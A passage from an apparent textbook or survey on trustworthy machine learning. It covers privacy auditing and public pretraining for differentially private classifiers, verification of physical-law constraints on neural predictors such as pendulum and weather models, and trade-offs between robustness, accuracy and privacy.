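The rows without pretraining understate how much performance is lost to privacy, because they come from a network that starts from hand-designed image features. These features cope well with noise but limit what the network can learn. On CheXpert, an ordinary network trained from scratch reached 87.3% without privacy and only 78.7% at ε = 8. So without public data, the loss at ε = 8 is closer to eight points than to one.

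Other groups have done better on CheXpert. The best private results that Mokhtari and colleagues cite are 86.3% at ε = 1 and 89.2% at ε = 8, after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. The best result without privacy is 93.7%. Their own experiments used a fixed 20 passes through the data, so they are better for comparing methods than for estimating the highest achievable accuracy. Several techniques that had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, such as training on multiple altered copies of each image, did not consistently help on the medical images there.

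The definition that Mokhtari and colleagues use protects single entries, so in CheXpert the unit of privacy is an image rather than a patient. The dataset has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. By the group rule, ε = 1 for an image becomes about 3.5 for an average patient, and more for someone who had many X-rays.

### Whether public data is public

A classifier that is first trained on web photographs and then trained privately on a clinic's scans protects the clinic's patients but not the people in the photographs. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling such a model privacy-preserving. They give the example of a man whose phone number the language model GPT-2 can complete because he once included it in a report to the government that ended up online. A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1, advertise the result as private, and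 still give out his number. Image collections have similar problems. ImageNet contains pictures of children and nudity, and the creators of TinyImages, the source of CIFAR-10, have withdrawn it.

One reply is that whoever put the information online did the harm, not the training. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini answer that a model can spread information far beyond where it was posted, much as someone can harm a stranger by collecting and publishing scattered details that were already public. They also doubt that developers could solve the problem by explaining the guarantee better, because people find differential privacy hard to understand even without two classes of data. They are more hopeful about pretraining only on carefully selected data or data whose owners have consented, but say that nobody knows yet whether this would help as much.

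Much of this dispute is about what the word "private" covers. The guarantee for the clinic's scans is true, and a developer isn't misleading anyone by naming the dataset it applies to and saying that the pretraining had no such guarantee. But neither the guarantee nor the disclosure helps the man with the phone number.

They also question how useful public pretraining is. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet learns to recognise these classes before private training starts. CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without using any of its training pictures, which amounts to ε = 0. Sensitive data may have no such public counterpart. However, *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that public data can help even when it is unlabelled or differs in kind from the private data.

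The medical results support both positions. A large relative of CLIP scored 50.7% on EyePACS without private training, which is no better than guessing. Yet pretraining on ImageNet, which mostly shows everyday objects, raised the private result on EyePACS at ε = 8 by 13 points. On CheXpert at ε = 1 it added only 0.3 points, and even pretraining on two billion web images added only about 2.5. A clinic therefore has to test on its own kind of data whether pretraining on public images makes up for the noise.

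### Auditing the guarantee

The accountant's proof gives an upper limit on ε. An attack can give a lower limit. With δ included, the limit on membership tests from the last section is

(hit rate − δ) / false-alarm rate ≤ e^ε,

so a test that does well shows that ε is at least the logarithm of the left side. In an audit, the auditor adds a conspicuous record to the training data, trains many networks with it and many without it, and measures how well a test can tell the two groups apart. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

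Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found such a case. A variant of DP-SGD called backpropagation clipping had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.21, far better than anything before it. The auditors took one MNIST test image, added a checkerboard pattern in the corner, gave it a wrong label, and put it in the training set. They trained 100,000 networks with this record and 100,000 without it, and guessed "in" whenever a network's loss on the record was below 2.64. The guess was "in" for 4,922 of the networks trained with the record and for 174 of the others. Even after a very generous allowance for luck, the hit rate was at least 4.491% and the false-alarm rate at most 0.274%, so

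ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79,

more than ten times the claimed value.

The error came from an extra division by the batch size. The training loss was an average over the batch, so each record's signal had already been divided by the batch size when the code clipped it. The code then divided the clipping limit by the batch size again when it calculated the noise. With batches of 4,096 records, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers acknowledged the error and began fixing it, but the accuracy drops considerably with the right amount of noise. Inexperience doesn't explain the mistake, since two of the six developers, Near and Darais, went on to write NIST's guidelines on differential privacy.

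The auditors used 200,000 networks, but they estimate that 1,000 would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 with 99% confidence, and that the smaller test would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. Failing to reject that value would not have confirmed the guarantee, though.

Such errors are still common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, checked 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs the code on two neighbouring datasets with identical random choices and, on the second run, replays the noisy outputs of the first. Any other step supposed to be independent of the data should then give identical results, and a difference reveals a leak. The tool also measures the distance between the inputs to each noisy step and compares it with the limit the programmer declared. This kind of check can catch a wrong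 division by the batch size.

Training even a thousand copies of a large network takes too much computation. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) replaces many runs with many planted records. The auditor flips a coin for each planted record to decide whether to include it, trains one network, and then guesses which records were included, skipping any it is unsure about. If δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73.1% for ε = 1. If 800 out of 1,000 guesses are right, then with 95% confidence the true rate is at least about 77.8%, so ε is at least about 1.25.

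These lower limits are valid, but they can be far below the true ε, as *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains. Part of the gap comes from weak attacks. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a stronger membership test and raised the lower limit on CIFAR-10 by up to three times. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims limits that match the true values for several private procedures.

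Some published lower limits were also too high. The original audit calculated a limit for several numbers of guesses and reported the largest, which made it more likely that chance would inflate the result. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) repeated the audit's CIFAR-10 experiment with 5,000 planted records and corrected for this choice. The lower limit fell by 34% when the proven ε was 1 and by 13% when it was 8. These figures are for auditors who can look inside the training process. The paper says that one-run audits still leave a gap for auditors who see only the finished classifier's answers.

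### Certificates for single predictions

A clinic that never publishes its network can train it without differential privacy and add noise to each answer instead. In the worst case, one record could flip any answer, so for a yes-or-no question, coded as 1 or 0, the clinic has to add noise with an average size of 1/ε and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5. At ε = 1, the noise reverses about 30% of the answers. Each answer also weakens the privacy guarantee, whereas a network trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of questions without weakening it further.

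Most predictions don't depend on any single training record. A clear case of eye disease, for example, would probably get the same label if any one patient's record were left out. Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) prove this for individual predictions in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* by applying interval bounds to training. For each weight, they keep a range guaranteed to contain its value after training on any dataset with up to k records added and up to k removed.

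Suppose a batch of four records gives gradients of −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for one weight, after clipping to between −1 and 1. Their average is 0.2. If another record may replace one of these, the average is highest when a gradient of 1 replaces −0.1, which gives 1.9/4, or 0.475, and lowest when −1 replaces 0.4, which gives −0.6/4, or −0.15. In a batch of 5,000, the range would be less than 0.001 wide. At the next step, the weight already has a range of possible values, so each gradient becomes a range too, and the ranges grow as training continues.

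After training, the verifier runs the network on the new picture with these ranges in place of the weights. If every network in the ranges gives the same label, no change of up to k records could have altered that label. These ranges come with a proof, unlike those in the earlier method for local classification privacy.

A certificate of this kind covers one picture and the clinic's actual dataset, whereas differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and everything that anyone could compute from the result. The clinic also can't leave out the noise for certified answers, because whether a proof succeeds depends on the private records. The proof might fail if one record were missing, so the absence of noise could reveal information about that record.

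Wicker and colleagues therefore reduce the noise gradually, according to the smallest number of changed records at which the proof fails. By their formula, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise still reverses about 28% of answers if the proof fails at 10 records, hardly fewer than before, but almost none if it first fails at 50. Certificates for just one or two records are therefore of little use for reducing noise at this ε, even though a patient might find them reassuring.

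One test of the method used scans of the retina. The network first learned from data treated as public, and then from 7,754 sensitive scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina. For small k, well over 90% of the test answers could be certified. Accuracy on the new condition ranged from about 60% to 86%, depending on the clipping limit, and tighter clipping gave more certificates but lower accuracy. With the reduced noise, the answers stayed accurate at values of ε up to ten times smaller than with the standard noise. Each value of k requires a separate training run that takes two to four times as long as ordinary training.

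Noisy answers have usually given a worse balance of privacy and accuracy than private training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which extends the same bounds to poisoned training data and to deleted records, describes the bounds as a significant step towards closing that gap. Even with them, private prediction doesn't protect the weights themselves, so the clinic can never release them.

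## Physical laws as constraints on a predictor

Consistency with physical law mainly concerns models that predict motion, such as that of the swing, where F is the energy gained. Physical laws can also constrain classifiers. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network that describes the objects in a picture should never report that A is on top of B, B on top of C, and C on top of A.

Qin and colleagues wrote the specification for a pendulum with friction. Its state consists of a horizontal position w, a height h and an angular velocity ω, and its energy is

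E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is the mass, l the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Friction can only remove energy. If the network predicts the state (w′, h′, ω′) for the next time step, the law is

F = E(w′, h′, ω′) − E(w, h, ω) ≤ 0, for every state in S.

With m = l = 1, g = 9.8 and height measured from the pivot, the energy at h = −0.5 and ω = 2 is −4.9 + 2 = −2.9. If the network predicts h′ = −0.45 and ω′ = 2.1, the new energy is −4.41 + 2.205 = −2.205, so F is 0.695 and the prediction breaks the law. We can detect this error without knowing the true next state.

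### Bounding squares and exponentials

The energy contains the square of the speed, and most verifiers in 2019 could check only weighted sums of the outputs. A flywheel gives a simpler example of the difficulty because its energy has no height term, so the law is just ω′² − ω² ≤ 0. Suppose a network predicts that the wheel loses a tenth of its speed at each step, so ω′ = 0.9ω. Then ω′² − ω² = −0.19ω², and the law holds at every speed. For speeds from 1 to 3, the true maximum is −0.19. A verifier that bounds the two squares separately finds that ω′² is at most 7.29 and ω² is at least 1, so its upper limit is 6.29, which is above zero and therefore can't prove that the law holds.

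Maximising the expression directly is hard in general, because squares are largest at the ends of their ranges, and a network with many outputs has too many combinations of ends to try. Qin and colleagues therefore relax the problem. If z lies between l and u, its square lies below the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve:

z² ≤ (l + u)z − lu.

The verifier replaces z² with a new variable that can take any value between the curve and the line. The allowed points form a convex set, which contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and a solver can reliably find the largest F over such a set. This set includes everything the network can produce, so if the largest F over it is at most zero, the network must satisfy the law.

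For the flywheel, the line is 3.6ω′ − 2.43, which equals 3.24ω − 2.43. The largest value of 3.24ω − 2.43 − ω² is about 0.19, which is much closer to the true maximum than 6.29 but still positive, so the proof fails. If the verifier splits the speeds at 2, the maxima become −0.14 and −0.76, and the proof succeeds. The line is never more than (u − l)²/4 above the curve, so halving a range cuts the largest error to a quarter.

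The requirement on expected label distance contains the terms exp(y_j), which the relaxation likewise bounds with straight lines. The line joining the ends of the exponential curve bounds it from above, and its tangents bound it from below. If the truck logit of the cat photograph could vary from 1.0 to 1.6, the relaxation would let its exponential at 1.3 be as high as 3.84, although the true value is 3.67. All these conditions are linear, and a standard solver took about 3 to 10 seconds per image on a network with 860,000 parameters.

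For the pendulum, adding a stricter, semidefinite condition that links all the products of variables at once let the researchers prove the law for 0.9 percentage points more of the test states at small radii and 4.8 points more at larger ones. This condition makes verification much slower, and they tried it only on a network with 120 parameters. Verification works less well when squares and exponentials are combined. In a check that a digit classifier never becomes almost certain of a label, the verification and adversarial bounds were 19.9 points apart at 2/255 and about 44 points apart at 6/255.

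### Two models of a pendulum

Qin and colleagues trained two networks on data from a physics simulator, with a time step of 0.1 seconds. Model B learned only to predict the next state accurately. Model A's training loss also penalised predicting the wrong energy or a rise in energy.

They then checked the law in a ball around each test state. At radius 0.02, each coordinate of the bob can vary by 1 cm and its angular velocity by 0.2 radians per second. Since the two coordinates vary independently, the ball also contains states in which the rod has stretched slightly. The specification is therefore slightly stricter than physics requires, and a counterexample may be a state that no pendulum could be in.

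At radius 0.02, the relaxation proved the law for 70.00% of the test states, while a brute-force search over 239,000 grid points found no violation for 73.98%. At radius 0.06, the gap between the two methods grew to 22.05 percentage points. Qin and colleagues treat the grid search as exact, although it could miss a violation between grid points. The search took about ten times as long as the relaxation, and it becomes impractical for larger systems. With three numbers in the state, 239,000 points allow about 62 values of each, but a state of ten numbers would need almost 10¹⁸ points for the same resolution.

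At radius 0.06, the verifier proved the law for 64.16% of test states with model A and 34.53% with model B. Other figures suggest that model A obeys the law around more states, and is not just easier to verify. The paper attributes the comparison with the grid search to model A, but that can't be right, because model A would then have passed the search on 86.21% of states at radius 0.06 and only 73.98% at 0.02, and a larger ball can't be easier to satisfy. The figures do fit model B, which an appendix names in a related comparison. If they are model B's, that model obeys the law around at most about 57% of states, fewer than the 64.16% proved for model A.

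Over a forecast of 200 steps, or 20 seconds, model A followed the simulator much more closely than model B. Model A's pendulum came to rest hanging straight down, while model B's kept swinging. A long forecast feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so small gains in energy can keep the pendulum moving. Ordinary testing would have favoured model B, because its average error for one step was 0.054, against 0.072 for model A. The comparison covers only one pair of networks and one plotted forecast. Model A had also learned to match the correct energy, which the law doesn't require, and that may explain part of its advantage.

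### A useless predictor that obeys the law

A predictor that always outputs "at rest at the bottom" satisfies the specification for every state a pendulum can really be in. With the numbers above, its predicted energy is always −9.8, the lowest a pendulum can have, so the energy never rises. For a pendulum without friction, the specification can require the energy to stay exactly the same, which rules this predictor out. But a predictor that returns the current state unchanged, so that the pendulum hangs motionless in mid-air, satisfies this stricter specification.

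*Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that every additional law rules out some wrong models, but that the remaining models can still be far from the true one unless the laws together determine the motion completely.

Training can actually end in a useless solution of this kind. A physics-informed neural network takes a time t as input and outputs the state of the system at that time. Its training loss penalises the residual, which is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation of motion, at a sample of times. For a frictionless pendulum at angle y, the equation is

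d²y/dt² = −(g/l) sin y.

A pendulum hanging still satisfies the equation of motion exactly, and so does one balanced upright. Only the starting position rules these solutions out. A network penalized for violating the equation can therefore predict the correct starting angle, violate the equation briefly while the predicted pendulum moves to one of the two resting positions, and incur no penalty after that.

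Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, trained 100 such networks in each of many settings. With a small network and a start at 25°, 98 of 100 learned the correct motion over 2.5 seconds. Over 5 seconds, none did, and all 100 predictions ended up in the hanging position. Larger networks did better, but for a start at 175° over 7.5 seconds, no design succeeded more than 1% of the time.

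### Penalties, built-in laws and corrections

A penalty for violating a physical law is easy to add to any training loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictor obeys the law. The penalty applies only at the sampled points, and training can accept a larger penalty in exchange for smaller errors elsewhere. Model A was trained with a penalty for rising energy, yet more than a third of its test states still lacked a proof at radius 0.06.

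A developer can instead design the network so that it can't break the law. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019) does this for the conservation of energy. The network outputs a single number H(q, p) for each position q and momentum p, and the predicted motion follows from its derivatives:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along this motion, H changes at the rate

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

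H therefore stays constant whatever the weights are, and no verifier is needed. But H is learned and may differ from the true energy. If it differs by at most e in every state, the true energy can drift by at most 2e, however long the forecast, apart from numerical integration errors. The figures in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (2026) fit this limit. On a pendulum, the learned H was off by at most 0.00020, and the energy drifted by at most 0.000216 over about 16 swings. The comparable unconstrained network in *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) drifted far from the true energy over several swings.

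The disadvantage is that the built-in law has to be true. On data from a real pendulum, the 2019 design cut the energy error from 390 to 14 in the paper's units, but its test error rose from 2.2 to 6.0. This is probably because a real pendulum loses energy to friction, which this kind of network can't represent.

*Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2020) suits systems with friction better. It trains two networks together. One proposes a direction of motion f̂(x), and the other gives an energy-like quantity V(x) that is zero only at the resting state. The model then changes the proposed motion as little as possible so that V falls fast enough:

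∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −αV(x), for every x.

Suppose ∇V is (3, 4), αV is 2 and the proposed motion is (1, 0). The dot product of ∇V and the motion is 3, but it must be at most −αV, which is −2. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from the motion gives (0.4, −0.8), which brings the product to exactly −2. Applying this correction wherever it is needed makes the condition hold at every state, including those far from the training data.

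V can't be the physical energy of a pendulum, though, because V has to keep falling, and friction removes no energy at the instant the pendulum stops at the top of each swing. The model also can't represent a pendulum balanced exactly upright, because V would have to fall there too. This guarantee is for continuous motion, and *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) gives one for models that predict the next state, as Qin and colleagues' networks do. If V is convex, halving the distance to the resting state at least halves V, so the model can move any prediction whose V is too high closer to that state.

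The remaining option is to let the network predict freely and then correct the output. In the pendulum example, the prediction h′ = −0.45, ω′ = 2.1 had too much energy. Keeping the height and lowering the speed to 1.74 brings the energy back to −2.9. The corrected prediction satisfies the law, but it may be no more accurate, because the error may have been in the height.

Most recent methods instead move the output to the nearest allowed point and include this step in training, so the network learns to work with it. The layer in *Pinet* (2025) always returns an allowed output when the allowed set is convex. The pairs of height and speed that satisfy the friction law form a convex set, but the pairs that keep energy exactly constant lie on a curve, which isn't convex. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) handles such conditions with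 repeated Newton-type steps. Its method needs at least as many outputs as equations, since otherwise the equations would leave nothing to learn from data. *DAE-HardNet* (2025) also includes conditions on rates of change, and notes that finding the exact nearest point takes a lot of computation. *HardNet++* (2026) covers general nonlinear equations and inequalities, and reports reliable results with little loss of performance on a control task.

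### Mass, water and energy in weather forecasts

Learned weather models predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead and feed the result back in, as the pendulum models do. Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, measured how much dry air, water and energy the atmosphere gains or loses in such forecasts. They used one ten-day forecast for each day of 2020. The mass of dry air should stay constant. Water and energy enter and leave the atmosphere, so for these the researchers measured the difference from the trend in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most of the learned models were trained. The table gives the drift in per cent per day:

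| Model | Type | Dry air | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS HRES | Physical equations | +0.0003 | −0.1014 | −0.0101 |
| Pangu-Weather | Learned | +0.0023 | −0.2703 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | Learned | −0.0031 | +0.1849 | −0.0023 |
| NeuralGCM | Hybrid | −0.0001 | +0.0183 | +0.0029 |

The learned models don't conserve water. Pangu-Weather's atmosphere dries by about 2.7% relative to ERA5 over ten days. NeuralGCM, which combines a solver for the physical equations with neural networks, does much better but takes about six times as much compute to train. GraphCast, a purely learned model, drifts slightly less in energy than NeuralGCM and much less than IFS HRES, the conventional European forecasting system, so the energy ranking doesn't follow model type. NeuralGCM's result for dry air is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation used surface pressure from ERA5 instead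 of the model's own.

A forecast can also obey a physical relation too closely. In the real atmosphere, gravity and pressure nearly balance vertically. By day ten, the learned models' forecasts were closer to this balance than ERA5 was. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to blurring. The models minimise average error, so they smooth out small-scale features whose position they can't predict, and a smoother atmosphere is closer to balance.

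Output correction works well here. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) added it to a version of the learned weather model FuXi in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*. After each step, the program adjusts atmospheric water to keep the mass of dry air constant, then rainfall to balance the water budget, then temperature to balance the energy budget. Each adjustment multiplies the values in all grid cells by the same factor. The error in dry-air mass fell by 80–95%, and the energy imbalance fell from around 10¹⁶ watts to around 10⁹. Rounding errors kept both from reaching zero.

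With the correction, an epoch of the main training phase took about 60 minutes instead of 50, and the forecasts improved, mostly from the fourth day on. The model also stopped predicting constant drizzle over deserts and the South Pole. But a single factor for the whole planet corrects only the global total. If the model wrongly heats the Arctic and cools the tropics by the same amount of energy, the budget balances and the correction does nothing.

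Lassen and colleagues tested learned models for errors that neither budgets nor average accuracy would reveal. Using ERA5 data for 772 past winter dates when an index of the circulation around the Arctic was near its average, they found 672 combinations of earlier conditions, such as wind and wave activity, that predicted how the index would develop. They checked whether forecasts from the same dates followed these patterns. FengWu had the lowest errors for temperature and wind at every forecast range, but its average error on the patterns over days 6 to 10 was 0.15, compared with 0.09 for Pangu-Weather.

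The patterns are correlations, not established causes, and some summarise weeks of earlier weather that the models never receive as input. The experiment also compares the patterns with forecast accuracy, not with conservation, so the claim that a model can satisfy conservation laws and still get the motion wrong depends on the mathematical argument.

### Certified limits on the error

If the equation of motion is known, one can require a proven limit on the distance between the prediction and the true solution, which is stricter than requiring the prediction to obey a law. A predictor that always answers "at rest" would fail this test. The residual of a physics-informed network does not necessarily provide such a limit. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, notes that most work does not guarantee that a small residual means a small error.

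Some equations greatly magnify errors. For example, the solution of du/dt = 10u with u(0) = 0 is zero at all times. The function 0.0001 · (e^(10t) − 1) satisfies the initial condition and has a residual of only 0.001 everywhere, but it reaches 2.2 at t = 1. In practice, developers also measure the residual only at sampled points, so it may be larger between them.

Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) avoid both problems in *Learn and Verify* by training networks to bound the solution from below and above. For an equation du/dt = f(t, u) with u(0) = a, they look for a lower function that starts at or below a and satisfies du/dt ≤ f(t, u), and an upper function that satisfies the reverse inequalities. The true solution must then lie between the two. For example, if du/dt = −u and u(0) = 1, then 1 − t is a valid lower function and 1 − t + t²/2 is a valid upper function. At t = 0.5, the bounds are 0.5 and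 0.625, and the true value is about 0.607.

Tanaka and Yatabe use interval arithmetic, the same idea as interval bound propagation, to check the inequalities at every time and not just at sampled ones. They round every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that rounding can't invalidate the proof. If the check fails on a time interval, they split it. They demonstrated the method on three nonlinear equations, each with a single unknown that depends only on time, whereas weather involves many quantities that also vary in space.

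Other papers derive limits for different cases. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) adds a lower limit on the error to the usual upper one, which shows how much the upper limit could overstate the error. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) certifies networks whose output is defined on a mesh, and separately treats the error from replacing the continuous equation with a mesh. Liu shows that a proven bound on the residual does limit the error for two types of equation used in control engineering. One of them, the Lyapunov equation, describes an energy-like quantity that falls as a system settles. An engineer can prove that the system is stable without solving this equation accurately. A proven bound on the residual in one direction is enough, because it ensures that the network's own output always falls.

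## Whether the requirements can hold together

Robustness, invariance and differential privacy can conflict only when the classifier must also be accurate. A classifier that labels every picture 7 is perfectly robust and invariant, because no perturbation, rotation, change of colour or other transformation changes its label. If the developer picked the label without looking at the data, the training is also differentially private, with ε and δ both zero. This classifier meets all three requirements but labels only about 10% of MNIST images correctly.

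*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that if a classifier's accuracy is below one half, making it more robust lowers its accuracy on perturbed inputs. Suppose there are two labels, the classifier is right on a share A of ordinary inputs, and a random perturbation leaves the predicted label unchanged with probability s, whether or not that label was right. Changing a wrong label makes it right, so the accuracy after the perturbation is As + (1 − A)(1 − s). With A = 0.4, raising s from 0.6 to 1 lowers this accuracy from 48% to 40%.

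### A task where robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise;
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent normal variables with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

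When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to r = 2η = 0.06, they can't reverse the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, but they can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. This shift lowers the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.13%.

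Other classifiers can't avoid the problem. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unattacked input with the other label whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the ordinary data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of them. It must therefore give the wrong label to at least four fifths of the attacked inputs that look the same, and its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 20%, or 19%. (Making its errors on other inputs would gain it less.) In general,

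accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × ordinary error rate.

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% accuracy under attack. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, for any r below 1. More training data would not raise the limit, because it applies to every classifier, however it was trained.

The construction needs a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, weak features that are nearly decisive together, and an attacker who can move all the weak features to values typical of the other label. The last premise is the most questionable. In a typical attacked input, the weak features favour the wrong label by about 66 million to 1, while the strong feature favours the right one by only 19 to 1, so someone who didn't know about the attack would be correct to choose the wrong label. The specification fails here for the same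 reason it fails when the balls around a 3 and an 8 overlap.

### Classes that are far apart

Whether real pictures resemble this task depends on how close their classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest L∞ distance between training images with different labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet's classes.

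| Dataset | Usual radius r | 2r | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

If the classes are more than 2r apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It gives each picture the label of the nearest class. A picture moved by at most r is still within r of its own class, and by the triangle inequality it is more than r from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in image classification. This argument doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, because normal variables can take any value and so its two classes overlap.

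The measurements cover only the collected images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and rare pictures may lie closer together. A larger difficulty is that their classifier needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, not just those in the training set. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that even if a robust classifier exists, it may not be possible to learn it from data. In its example, the sign of one coordinate always gives the label, so an accurate classifier is easy to learn. But if an attacker can reverse that sign, a robust classifier has to rely on the other coordinates, whose pattern may be much harder to learn.

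The networks that Yang and colleagues trained fit this explanation. They compared ordinary training with several robust methods, including TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for a picture and its attacked copy. On MNIST, accuracy and robustness did not visibly conflict. Their larger network reached 99.59% ordinary accuracy and 98.73% under attack with TRADES, compared with 99.51% and 86.01% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.81% ordinary accuracy and 0% under attack, while the most robust setting of TRADES gave 84.46% and 48.58%. Standard adversarial training made the network robust around the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with about 93% accuracy under attack, but it reached only 43.51% under attack on new pictures.

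Methods that help networks generalise should then ease the conflict, and to some extent they do. One such method, dropout, randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, adding dropout to one setting of TRADES raised ordinary accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%.

More data and larger networks have helped more. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is more accurate than the network trained with TRADES, by about 9 points on ordinary pictures and 27 points under attack, at practically the same radius and against a stronger set of attacks. Much of the apparent trade-off therefore came from the methods and data of the time. The trade-off may not disappear completely, since the scaling law that Brau and colleagues describe levels off before 100%.

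Requiring a classifier to be invariant can lower its accuracy in a way that more data can't fix. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that ignores colour can't be as accurate in the training environments as one that uses it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that causal reasoning resolves such conflicts, because features that cause the label stay predictive when the environment changes and shortcuts don't. It defines accuracy as accuracy after such changes. This is a sensible way to choose between invariance and accuracy in the training environments, but it gives up some of that accuracy rather than achieving both.

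### Robust training and membership

Robust training can also weaken privacy. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, ran membership inference attacks on networks trained with six robust methods. Three train on adversarial examples, and three on computed worst-case bounds. The attacks used the network's confidence in the correct label to guess whether a picture came from the training set or the test set. Both were equally likely, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

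On CIFAR-10, the guesses were right 57.43% of the time for an ordinary network and 74.89% for one with standard adversarial training at radius 8/255. A new version of the test, which perturbs the picture before measuring the confidence, raised the second figure to 75.67%, because the network was much more robust on training pictures (96% accuracy under attack) than on test pictures (47%). Differentially private training with ε = 1 and δ = 0 would limit such guesses to about 73% accuracy.

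Networks trained with larger radii leaked more, and the same test was right 66.54% of the time at 2/255 and 72.43% at 4/255. Song and colleagues also removed ten training pictures at a time and retrained the networks. Confidence on the removed pictures changed more for the robust network, so each record influenced that network more. One would expect this from training that fits a whole ball around every record.

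The largest effect was on a set of face photographs with 1,900 training images, where training with interval bounds raised the attacker's success from 55.85% to 76.05%, about 4.5 times as far above chance. The paper concludes that all six methods increase the risk, but its Fashion-MNIST results don't support this for the methods based on bounds. The attacker was right at most 52.67% of the time against networks trained with those methods, compared with 57.12% against the ordinary network.

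The networks trained with bounds did not fit the Fashion-MNIST training pictures well, so an attacker had less to detect. When Song and colleagues used only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, which a small network could fit, one of these training methods raised the attacker's success from 71.50% to as much as 78.50%. The leak therefore seems to come from memorising the training pictures, which robust training encourages, and not from robustness itself.

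In another experiment that supports this, Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes the network treat ordinary and attacked pictures more alike. On Fashion-MNIST, robustness and privacy improved together, as accuracy under attack rose from 68.06% to 78.65% and the privacy attacker's success fell from 64.49% to 51.49%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 90.88% to 86.98%. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is fundamental.

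Private training could in turn make a classifier more or less robust. The noise in DP-SGD leaves small random weights on irrelevant inputs, and an L∞ attack can exploit all of them at once. But noise can also stop training from picking up weak features, which were the fragile ones in the task Tsipras and colleagues studied. With enough records the noise hardly matters, and private training on that task could then produce a classifier with about 99% accuracy and almost no robustness to attack. A small ε is therefore no evidence of robustness, and a developer still has to test the private classifier with attacks or verify it.

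### Private training and small groups

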